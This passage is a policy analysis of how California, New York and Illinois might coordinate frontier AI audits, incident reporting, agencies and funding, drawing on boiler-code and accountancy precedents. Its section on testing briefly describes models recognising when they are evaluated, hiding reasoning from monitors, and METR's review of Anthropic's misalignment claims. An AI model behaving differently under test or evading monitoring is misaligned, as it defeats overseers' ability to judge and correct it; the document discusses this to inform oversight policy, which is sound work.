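California's SB 813, which Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, has the state's Government Operations Agency designate independent verification organizations, but no developer has to hire one. Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit over harm caused by a model, but it does not decide the case.

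An earlier version of the bill would have created a commission to write two sets of standards, one for minimum legal compliance and a more demanding one for safety, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The final law has no commission. Applicants instead propose their own benchmarks, metrics and methods, and the agency judges whether the applicants have enough expertise and independence. Two organizations designated by the state could therefore test the same model in different ways and reach different conclusions.

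Where practicable, the agency must avoid duplicate work by accepting audits prepared for "substantially similar requirements", provided they also meet California's requirements. An Illinois audit could qualify. This provision is the closest any enacted frontier AI law comes to mutual recognition, but it will have little effect until California requires its own audit.

A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, as CIO Dive reports. Executive Order N-9-26, which the Governor of California signed on 18 September, sped up the implementation of both laws. The agency must now publish its criteria for verification organizations by 1 May 2027, eight months before the statutory deadline, and finish preparing the registry by 1 December 2027.

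The order also called for the agency to recommend by 16 November whether the law should go further by placing verification organizations inside large developers' offices, having them check frameworks and risk assessments, and requiring them to test a "kill switch" for each frontier model.

The recommendations, published two days after that deadline, went beyond those questions. The state would set baseline standards itself and require independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). The news site Lost Coast Outpost adds, in *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), that the state would license auditors, could revoke their licences, and would consider assigning them to companies instead of letting companies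 choose. The recommendations also included a 48-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which would replace California's long deadline and be shorter than New York's and Illinois's.

All of this needs legislation, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers. Legislators have also begun work on a bill, the Assure Act, that would place auditors inside major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more developers (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*).

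### New York's proposed examiners

New York's proposed RAISE Act 2.0, introduced at the end of October 2026, would have state-licensed "frontier examiners" evaluate developers' safety practices and risk assessments. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that the bill would cover companies that develop frontier models and have spent more than $1 billion on them over three years. This would include well-funded companies with no product to sell, which the current revenue threshold misses. The state's AI office could also limit the computing power a developer uses for training or automated research if necessary to reduce catastrophic risk.

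Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told StateScoop that outsiders investigating the Hugging Face break-in had limited access to company information and only a few days to work. Examiners with legal powers could insist on more access and more time. New York is setting up a centre at Binghamton University that will test AI systems independently, according to Slashdot's *New York Launches Nation's First State AI Testing Program* (2026). A public laboratory like this could also run tests for other states, if they trusted its work.

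| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California's recommendations | New York's RAISE Act 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law, with audits from 2028 | Law, with criteria due by May 2027 | Report to the governor | Bill |
| Must developers use an auditor? | Yes, every year | No | Yes | Yes |
| Who approves the auditor? | Nobody | State agency designates | State licenses | State licenses |
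| What does the auditor examine? | Compliance with one section of the act | Risks of a model, by the auditor's own methods | Safety at every stage, against state standards | Safety practices and risk assessments |

An auditor who qualifies in one state could easily fail to qualify in another. A large accounting firm that knows how to audit records and has hired a few AI safety specialists would probably meet Illinois's requirements, but California might refuse to designate it because the firm has little experience assessing what models can do. California could designate a small nonprofit that runs excellent hacking tests, but the nonprofit might not be able to audit a company's internal controls to the standard Illinois expects.

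States could also disagree about auditors' conflicts of interest. Suppose one of the auditor's researchers used to work for the developer and still owns shares in it. The Illinois act's ban on financial interests applies to the auditing organization, and the act requires the audit report to disclose conflicts among the organization's staff. California's agency could decide that the shares made the organization unfit. If California began assigning auditors, it might also reject an audit by any firm the developer had picked.

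### How one boiler inspection came to serve many states

Steam boiler manufacturers once faced much the same problem. In 1905 a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people, and two years later the state passed a boiler safety law. Ohio followed in 1911. Other states and cities wrote their own rules, so a boiler that was legal in one place could be illegal in the next. In 1911 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a professional association, set up a committee to write a common code. ASME gave final approval to the code, known as the 1914 edition, early in 1915.

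The code told manufacturers how to calculate a safe pressure. For a boiler's cylindrical shell, they multiplied the steel's tensile strength by its thickness and by the efficiency of the riveted joint, then divided by the radius and by a safety factor of five. Half-inch plate with a strength of 55,000 pounds per square inch, an 85 percent joint and a 30-inch radius gives:

55,000 × 0.5 × 0.85 ÷ (30 × 5) ≈ 156 pounds per square inch

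An inspector in Ohio and another in Massachusetts would get the same answer. Later editions reduced the safety factor as materials and inspection improved.

States still needed a reason to trust one another's inspectors. In 1919 Ohio's chief inspector, Carl Myers, organised the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors, whose members are the officials who enforce boiler laws. The board gave inspectors a common examination and commission, and kept a register of boilers.

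Under the modern system, a manufacturer first shows ASME that its quality controls work, which earns it the right to use the society's stamp. An inspector with a National Board commission, who often works for an insurance company, checks the boiler during construction, watches a pressure test and signs a report. The manufacturer can then sell that boiler in other states without a second construction inspection. The state where the boiler operates still checks its installation and inspects it periodically.

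Nearly every state now applies at least part of the boiler code, though this took decades. The code's success depended on a measurable hazard and a test that inspectors could repeat. Explosions were common enough for engineers to learn from them. Many inspectors worked for insurers, which lost money when a boiler they had passed blew up. An AI auditor that misses a dangerous ability might lose its reputation, but it does not pay for the damage.

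### How accountants' licences cross state lines

In accounting, states recognise people instead of products. Under the Uniform Accountancy Act, a certified public accountant licensed in one state can serve clients in another without getting a second licence. The accountants' professional institute and the association of state licensing boards write the act together. It does not come from the Uniform Law Commission, despite its name.

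The sponsors added this provision in the late 1990s. The accountant's home state had to have requirements "substantially equivalent" to the act's: 150 semester hours of higher education, a year of experience and a pass in the national examination. Early versions let the other state ask for notice and a fee, but later ones dropped both. An accountant who works in another state automatically accepts that state's power to discipline them, and must stop work there if the home licence lapses. By the mid-2010s nearly every state had adopted the idea, with Hawaii the main holdout.

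States found this easier to accept because they had all used the same examination for decades. They still worried about lax enforcement elsewhere. When California dropped its notice and fee in 2013, its legislature told the licensing board to review how well other states disciplined their accountants. The board could restore the old requirements for accountants from any state that fell short.

In January 2025 Ohio passed a law that lets accounting candidates replace the fifth year of study with a second year of work experience, and other states soon followed. If recognition depended on whether states had equivalent laws, the change could have ended the right of every accountant in Ohio to work in other states, including those who had met the old standard. The sponsors revised the model act that year so that recognition depends on the individual's qualifications.

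States could apply that lesson to AI auditors. Illinois could accept any licensed auditor who met a shared standard of competence and independence, regardless of which state issued the licence or what else that state required. Illinois would also need the power to discipline the auditor for bad work on an Illinois audit.

Developers do not have to wait for states to formally recognize each other's audits. Illinois lets developers choose any auditor who meets the statute's requirements, so a developer could hire an organization that California had designated to write one report that satisfied both states. This would work for a compliance audit, which mostly checks a developer's records against its promises. Relying on another state's capability test is harder, because states would first have to agree on what makes a good test.

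### Whether AI tests are ready for a code

Engineers can write a safe pressure into a boiler code because they understand how steel fails, but AI researchers have no comparable formula for turning a test score into a probability of catastrophe. Anthropic faced this problem in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards. Its tests had not shown that the model could significantly help people build biological or chemical weapons, but the company could not rule it out.

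Tests are more convincing when a model succeeds than when it fails. A model that fails to break into a well-defended network might have succeeded with a better prompt, more computing time or extra software. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested whether models could tell transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of ordinary use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for human readers.

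Newer models have made some checks harder. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve difficult problems without visible reasoning, so an evaluator who reads a model's written reasoning for signs of deception may miss more. Tests can also become less useful over time. SWE-bench Verified was a leading measure of programming ability until February 2026, when OpenAI said it had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct answers. A state that had written that benchmark into law would have had to keep using it until the legislature changed the law.

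The reporter Reed Albergotti makes a broader version of this objection in *US needs nimble approach to technological governance* (2026), arguing that laws like SB 813 become outdated almost immediately. The criticism is weaker against SB 813 than against a law that names particular tests, because SB 813 names none and tells the agency to review its criteria regularly. However, states that leave the methods to each auditor cannot expect comparable results.

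The most detailed public example of outside review shows that a review's findings can depend on what the reviewer is allowed to see. In October 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, or pursuing goals their developer did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. It found Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR also saw examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, which led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

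A compliance audit might well have passed Anthropic, since the company had written the report it promised. METR asked whether the evidence supported the conclusion, which is closer to what a state would want to know. But the answer was experts' best guess, and other experts might have disagreed. States already accept one another's expert judgments about insurers' finances and can do the same here, but they would be trusting the evaluator more than the method.

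Developers have begun to give evaluators better access voluntarily. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access much like its own employees', and compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic can ask for narrow redactions but cannot veto what METR publishes. In November OpenAI agreed to similar arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each evaluator works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays in publication.

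AI companies can stop working with an auditor whose conclusions they dislike, but banks can't do the same with their examiners, who work for the government. Lost Coast Outpost reports that Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs". Most of that pressure would disappear if California assigned the auditors, but a state might struggle to find enough of them, since METR already works inside both companies.

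If the same few organizations test every leading developer, states will receive similar evaluations even if their laws differ. Any mistakes in those evaluations would also reach every state, so regulators should keep some ability to commission a second evaluation.

On this evidence, states cannot yet write a code that certifies a frontier model as safe, the way a stamp certifies a boiler, but they could standardise how developers and auditors report their tests. A useful report would state which version of the model the testers used, whether its safeguards were on, what tools and how many attempts it had, and who chose the tasks. Two states could then tell whether they were looking at the same evidence, even if they disagreed about what it showed. States could also agree on which test results trigger further steps, such as a second evaluation before release for a model that carried out a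 serious cyberattack.

### Standards that change after a state adopts them

Once experts agree on a testing standard, a state can adopt it by reference, meaning that its law cites the outside document instead of copying it. The three frontier laws already allow a weak version of this. Each large developer's framework must describe how the company incorporates national and international standards and industry-consensus best practices. A company that commits in its framework to a particular standard is bound by it, but the laws do not require companies to choose the same one.

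A firmer rule would require everyone to follow a named document, and legislators would have to decide what happens when that document changes. If the law names a fixed edition, such as the 2028 one, it stays clear but becomes outdated, and states that update at different times will have different requirements. Referring to whichever edition is current would keep the states' requirements the same and have developers follow the latest science. However, this raises the same delegation problem as automatically adopting the NAIC's accounting manual for insurers. State agencies could avoid that problem by adopting each new edition themselves on an agreed date, but those in California and Illinois would first need the rulemaking power that New York's office has.

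Outside bodies can also have interests of their own. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held ASME liable under antitrust law for abuse of its boiler code. An executive of the leading maker of a boiler safety device, who also served on a code subcommittee, helped arrange an official letter suggesting that a new competitor's device was unsafe. His company's salespeople then used the letter against the competitor. SB 813 requires California's working groups to include both AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. These companies can watch one another, but they all have an interest in tests that are cheap to pass.

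A federal standard would carry more authority, but a new administration can rewrite it. The Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, with a new emphasis on competitiveness and security. Illinois's act addresses part of this problem by requiring the state agency to update its guidance if a federal document that the state has accepted in place of its own law stops meeting the act's conditions. The act does not specify whether a developer halfway through a federal audit could finish it and have it count.

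Illinois also requires any federal replacement to mandate audits of incident reporting, which the state's own audit does not cover. A federal rule that copied the Illinois audit exactly would therefore not qualify.

Even if the standard stayed the same, states could not rely on an old model test for as long as they rely on a boiler's stamp. Unlike a boiler's rated pressure, a model's abilities can increase after testing if its developer connects the model to new tools or gives it more time to work on a problem. States that accept one another's test results would need to agree on when those results expire and which changes require the developer to test again.

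## Which bodies could coordinate the states, and with what money and staff

Writing common forms and joint guidance and running shared audits takes staff and money, and nobody has that job for frontier AI. Governors, attorneys general and legislators have each begun working together across state lines, but none of their groups can receive incident reports or inspect developers. The state agencies that can receive reports have had at most a year to prepare.

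### The governors' council

The National Governors Association (NGA) brings together the governors of the states and US territories. It cannot bind them, and mostly publishes policy positions and research and holds meetings. But a governor can veto a bill, propose a budget and tell state agencies to cooperate, so an agreement among governors could achieve more than the association could by itself.

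Governor Wes Moore of Maryland, who chairs the National Governors Association (NGA), announced a bipartisan group on AI on 1 October 2026. "The governors cannot just sit on our hands," he said in an interview (ABC News, *Wes Moore forms bipartisan governors group on AI, citing federal inaction*, 2026). The previous month, governors in Maryland, California, Illinois, Oregon and Virginia had issued executive orders or taken other steps on AI. Moore admitted that parts of an AI order he signed in 2024 were "antiquated now".

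The group became the Governors Council to Secure American AI Dominance. Two Democrats, Moore and Josh Stein of North Carolina, lead it with two Republicans, Mike Braun of Indiana and Spencer Cox of Utah. It published its principles on 22 November, less than eight weeks after Moore's announcement. The principles are meant partly to promote "consistency across state frameworks" and to inform the incoming Congress, according to the National Governors Association's *Governors Call for AI Action* (2026).

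Under the principles, the federal government would handle national and international risks from AI development, and states would govern its use. According to *‘Humans must stay in control’* (Stanciuc, 2026), the governors also want policies that advance innovation and protect the public, help for workers whose jobs AI disrupts, and regularly reviewed safeguards that match credible evidence of risk. They want federal and state rules that do not conflict, duplicate one another or favour large companies. The plan includes independent safety reviews of advanced models and would require developers to report serious security breaches and safety incidents.

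A bipartisan group of governors supports the two duties that states most need to coordinate. But the council would leave the regulation of AI development to Washington, and with it most of that work, because the California, New York and Illinois laws regulate development. None of the council's four leaders governs a state with a frontier AI law. The council is therefore better placed to negotiate a federal standard than to keep the existing state laws aligned.

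The governors are still involved in the subject. Charles (2026), in *Governors Admit They Don't Understand AI*, a column critical of the council, notes that the governors will judge any attempt at preemption against the NGA's standing principles on federalism. Cox had already defended a state role in regulating aspects of both development and deployment, according to Nextgov's *Republican governor asserts states’ right to legislate AI* (2026), though his main concern was harm to children. If Congress does not act, the council could ask governors, including those of states without a frontier law, to support a common form or a shared office.

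A coordinating body would need money. *NGA, RAISE US Announce $1 Million Partnership to Promote States’ Efforts* (Peck, 2026) describes a partnership between the National Governors Association and RAISE US to support state AI policy. RAISE US works to help people move into jobs in an AI economy and is unrelated to New York's RAISE Act. A million dollars would pay a few specialists for a year, but this money is mainly for work on jobs, not for testing models.

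### Attorneys general acting together

Attorneys general have more direct power than governors over companies that break the law, and they have long used it together. In a typical multistate case, a few offices lead the investigation and negotiate for the rest. In 1998, the attorneys general of 46 states settled with the largest tobacco companies, which agreed to pay more than $200 billion over 25 years and accept the same limits on marketing in every participating state.

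A joint settlement could do something similar for AI. If a developer misled customers about its safety practices, attorneys general could sue under their states' ordinary consumer protection laws and ask for the same testing and reporting commitments in each settlement. States with no frontier AI law could take part. However, the attorneys general would have to show that the company had broken an existing law, and the settlement would bind only that company and would probably come after the harm.

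So far, the attorneys general have mostly coordinated by writing letters. Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025) describes one opposing preemption. On 24 September 2026, another group of them asked congressional leaders for "comprehensive federal regulation and safety protocols", citing the break-in at Hugging Face. ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI, warn of risks* (2026) counts 23 states, but its list of signers has 24 counting New York, plus the District of Columbia and American Samoa.

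The signers wanted federal oversight of safety testing, international cooperation on the pace of AI development, and leaders able to make safer decisions without pressure to maximise profit. They wrote that they were already working to hold AI developers accountable under existing state laws, but that federal oversight was urgent. The attorneys general of California, New York and Illinois signed, as did those of Massachusetts and Michigan, where legislators have proposed frontier bills. The letter shows that these offices can agree on a position quickly, but it does not commit them to share evidence or interpret the three frontier laws the same way.

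### Legislators ask the companies to agree on a pace

The sponsors of the three frontier laws have also acted together. On 3 September 2026, Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes of New York, Scott Wiener of California, and Daniel Didech and Mary Edly-Allen of Illinois issued *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). They called on frontier developers to immediately set up a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework, which the developers would negotiate among themselves and third parties could independently verify.

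The legislators wanted companies to coordinate until safety progress overtook the race to build more capable systems. The California State Senate's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact* links the appeal to the Hugging Face break-in and to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the first model to reach what the company calls its "critical" threshold for cybersecurity risk.

Although the proposal came from three states, it puts the duty on companies instead of coordinating state rules. Bores and colleagues chose this approach because they think AI will probably advance faster than "the current speed of government action". They stress that the framework would not replace state, federal or international measures. But their statement does not define a safe pace, choose a verifier or set a penalty for a company that refuses to join. An agreement among competitors to slow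 down could also breach antitrust law, and five legislators cannot exempt companies from that law.

Later that month, President Trump and technology leaders signed a voluntary accord that included internal and external reviews. Trump called it "morally binding", according to ABC News, but state officials cannot enforce it.

The statement is still evidence that the five legislators can agree on a text and publish it together. They could do the same with an amendment to the shared definition of a critical safety incident. But such a group depends on a few people staying in office, and both Wiener and Bores ran for Congress in 2026.

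### The working group behind Colorado's law

State legislators have already tried to coordinate AI bills. In 2023, James Maroney, a Democratic state senator from Connecticut, helped start a bipartisan working group that grew to include legislators from most states. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, hosted its meetings. Members compared definitions and shared drafts, and several introduced similar bills on algorithmic discrimination, in which an AI system treats people unfairly because of characteristics such as race or sex.

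Colorado was the first state to pass one. Its 2024 law would have required developers and users of "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination and to disclose key information to consumers, according to IAPP's open letter *Why now is the time to act on US state AI legislation*. These systems included software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Governor Jared Polis signed the bill but publicly expressed reservations and asked legislators to improve it.

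Other states did not follow. Connecticut's Senate passed similar bills in 2024 and 2025, but Governor Ned Lamont opposed the approach and the House never voted on either bill. Virginia's legislature passed its own bill in 2025, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it. Texas legislators removed most of the duties on private companies from their AI bill before passing it that year. Colorado then postponed its law from February to June 2026. After xAI sued and a court blocked enforcement, the state repealed the original law while reworking its approach.

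The working group produced similar text for the Colorado, Connecticut and Virginia bills, which shared many central terms, including "consequential decision" for the decisions they covered. But a shared draft did not give legislators enough votes or persuade governors to sign. The group consisted of legislators, and governors were the main obstacle in Connecticut and Virginia. A frontier AI group would therefore need to involve governors' staff from the start, which the NGA's council could arrange.

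Colorado's experience is weaker evidence that frontier rules will fail. Its law would have applied to many employers, lenders and landlords, some of whom knew little about the software they had bought. The frontier laws apply to a handful of developers, several of which supported them. Three states have also enacted the frontier text, so the working group's main failure has not recurred with frontier rules.

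How many states pass a bill seems to depend more on its subject than on whether legislators talk to one another. The IAPP letter lists 30 states with laws on deepfakes but only Colorado under comprehensive AI legislation. Rules against fake intimate images attract less opposition than rules like Colorado's on how businesses choose employees and customers. Opposition to mandatory outside evaluations of frontier models would probably be closer to what Colorado's law faced, because evaluations cost more than disclosure and developers disagree about them.

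The working group also did not test whether agencies in different states can apply the same law consistently. Colorado's discrimination law never took effect, so its attorney general never had to agree with another state on what "reasonable care" meant. The three frontier agencies will be the first that have to agree on the meaning of a shared AI text.

### Three agencies with different experience

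California, New York and Illinois gave their frontier laws to agencies that do very different work.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Office of Emergency Services | Office within the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Usual work | Disasters, emergency warnings and cyber threats | Supervision of banks, insurers and cryptocurrency companies | Disasters, homeland security and nuclear safety |
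| Most relevant experience | Runs a cybersecurity centre | Examines companies and enforces cybersecurity rules | Monitors nuclear plants |
| Who pays for the AI work | The state | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
| Can it add reporting requirements by regulation? | No | Yes | No |

California's Office of Emergency Services is good at passing on urgent warnings, and its warning centre operates around the clock. It manages billions of dollars a year, but most of that goes to local governments and others as disaster aid and grants, so the total is a poor measure of its capacity to assess AI models. Developers pay no fee under SB 53, so the office's AI work has to compete with wildfire and earthquake work for state money.

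California also divides the work among four offices, and all four would have to agree before the state could settle anything with New York.

New York's Department of Financial Services has the most suitable experience for supervising companies. It has roughly 1,400 employees, and its examiners routinely handle confidential records. The industries it regulates already pay its costs through assessments, so charging AI developers would fit its usual practice. But its examiners mostly know finance and cybersecurity. They can check whether a company followed its procedures, but they would need outside help to judge whether a test for biological weapons risk was sound.

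Illinois's agency has some experience of a similar problem, running a technical safety programme for a powerful company that helps pay for it. The agency employs radiation and nuclear specialists and monitors the state's 11 power reactors, all operated by Constellation. Fees from nuclear operators support the programme. AI is harder to monitor because no instrument can measure a model's intentions as clearly as a detector measures radiation.

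If the agencies pooled their work, they could divide the tasks among themselves. New York could lead on examining companies' records, and California could pass urgent warnings to other states. Illinois could use its audits to collect evidence on how auditors perform. Each agency would still make its own legal decisions. The other two would have to trust the lead agency's work enough to use it, so they should be free to send staff to take part.

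### Finding enough experts

Thierer and his critics agree that states will struggle to hire people who can assess frontier models. The governors' comments support this view. Charles quotes a social media post reporting that all four council leaders acknowledged that government does not understand AI well enough to regulate it.

California can attract experts, but it competes for them with the companies it regulates. The Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report on implementing SB 53 provides a small example. Of the people who wrote or advised on it, one has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar went to Anthropic, and Dean Ball went to OpenAI.

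Ziosi and twelve co-authors also note that even a disclosure law involves work that takes expertise, such as deciding how detailed a framework should be and which incident reports need attention first. If three agencies each hire two specialists for this work, it's possible that no agency will have both a biologist and someone who understands cyberattacks, while a joint team of six could include both.

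A shared office would not cost much. If it employed 20 specialists at $400,000 each per year, including salaries, equipment and overheads, it would need $8 million a year, or $1.6 million from each of five large developers. If three states each built a team of that size, the total would be $24 million a year, and the states would be competing for 60 people who are hard to find. Pooling would save the developers some money, but its main benefit would be letting the states share scarce experts.

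That budget would pay for staff to read reports, question developers and supervise auditors, but not for a leading test laboratory. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models itself, had about £66 million a year in 2025. States would have to rely on outside evaluators for much of their testing, perhaps with help from New York's new centre at Binghamton University.

### Why the NAIC's funding is hard to copy

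The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which coordinates state insurance regulators, has several hundred staff and an annual budget of well over $100 million. States' membership dues supply only a small percentage of this. Most of the money comes from fees that insurers and others pay, for example to file financial statements, submit policies electronically, buy data or have investments valued.

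Insurers and their agents make so many filings that the NAIC can charge a modest fee for each and still support a large staff. A few AI developers will send California, New York and Illinois perhaps several dozen routine documents a year, so a fee per filing would either raise very little or be high enough to give companies a reason to report less. Incident reports in particular should be free to file.

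Annual assessments are a better fit, and New York and Illinois already use them. But their laws let each state recover the cost of administering its own act, which probably does not include reviewing documents for California. Each state could pay for its own share of a joint office's work. California would use its general budget unless its legislature created a fee.

If five developers fund an office, its managers may hesitate to offend any of them. Randall made this complaint about the NAIC's dependence on insurers. The risk is greatest when a company can stop paying. Compulsory assessments reduce it, because a developer cannot withhold money over a finding it dislikes, though it could still lobby legislators to cut the office's budget. Multi-year budgets and a reserve would make that threat less immediate.

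Staff can also have conflicts of interest even if developers pay the office nothing. An official who hopes to work for Anthropic or OpenAI may be lenient with them. States could require staff to wait before joining a company they had supervised, though strict limits would make recruiting even harder. A ban on owning shares in developers would deter fewer good candidates.

### Party politics and the other states

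Party division is a problem, though not to the same degree everywhere. The Republican governors who opposed the 2025 moratorium wrote that states must "curb AI's worst excesses" while encouraging growth, as CIO Dive reported. The NGA council has leaders from both parties, and Illinois's House passed its frontier law unanimously.

Agreement on what regulation should require is much narrower. Nearly all the attorneys general who signed the September 2026 letter were Democrats, though Oklahoma's Gentner Drummond was a prominent exception. Trump has dismissed fears about AI as a "hoax", which makes supporting regulation politically riskier for Republican officials. A coordinating group would probably keep members from both parties longer if it worked on incident forms and secure information sharing before mandatory evaluations.

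The three states with frontier laws all have Democratic governors, so they can cooperate without bipartisan agreement. But their cooperation raises Thierer's objection that a few legislatures are setting rules for the whole country. Attention is concentrated in a few states, and the law firm Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) follows only the five that the firm considers leaders: California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New York and Virginia.

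California's law would cause this problem even without coordination, because it has national effects by itself. Consulting other states would make California's influence a little less one-sided. The NGA could nominate governors from states without frontier laws to comment on proposed forms and guidance, and those states' agencies could receive safety warnings. A state such as Texas could then object before the rules changed, but it still would not have a vote, because only Congress can give every state's voters a say in one set of rules.
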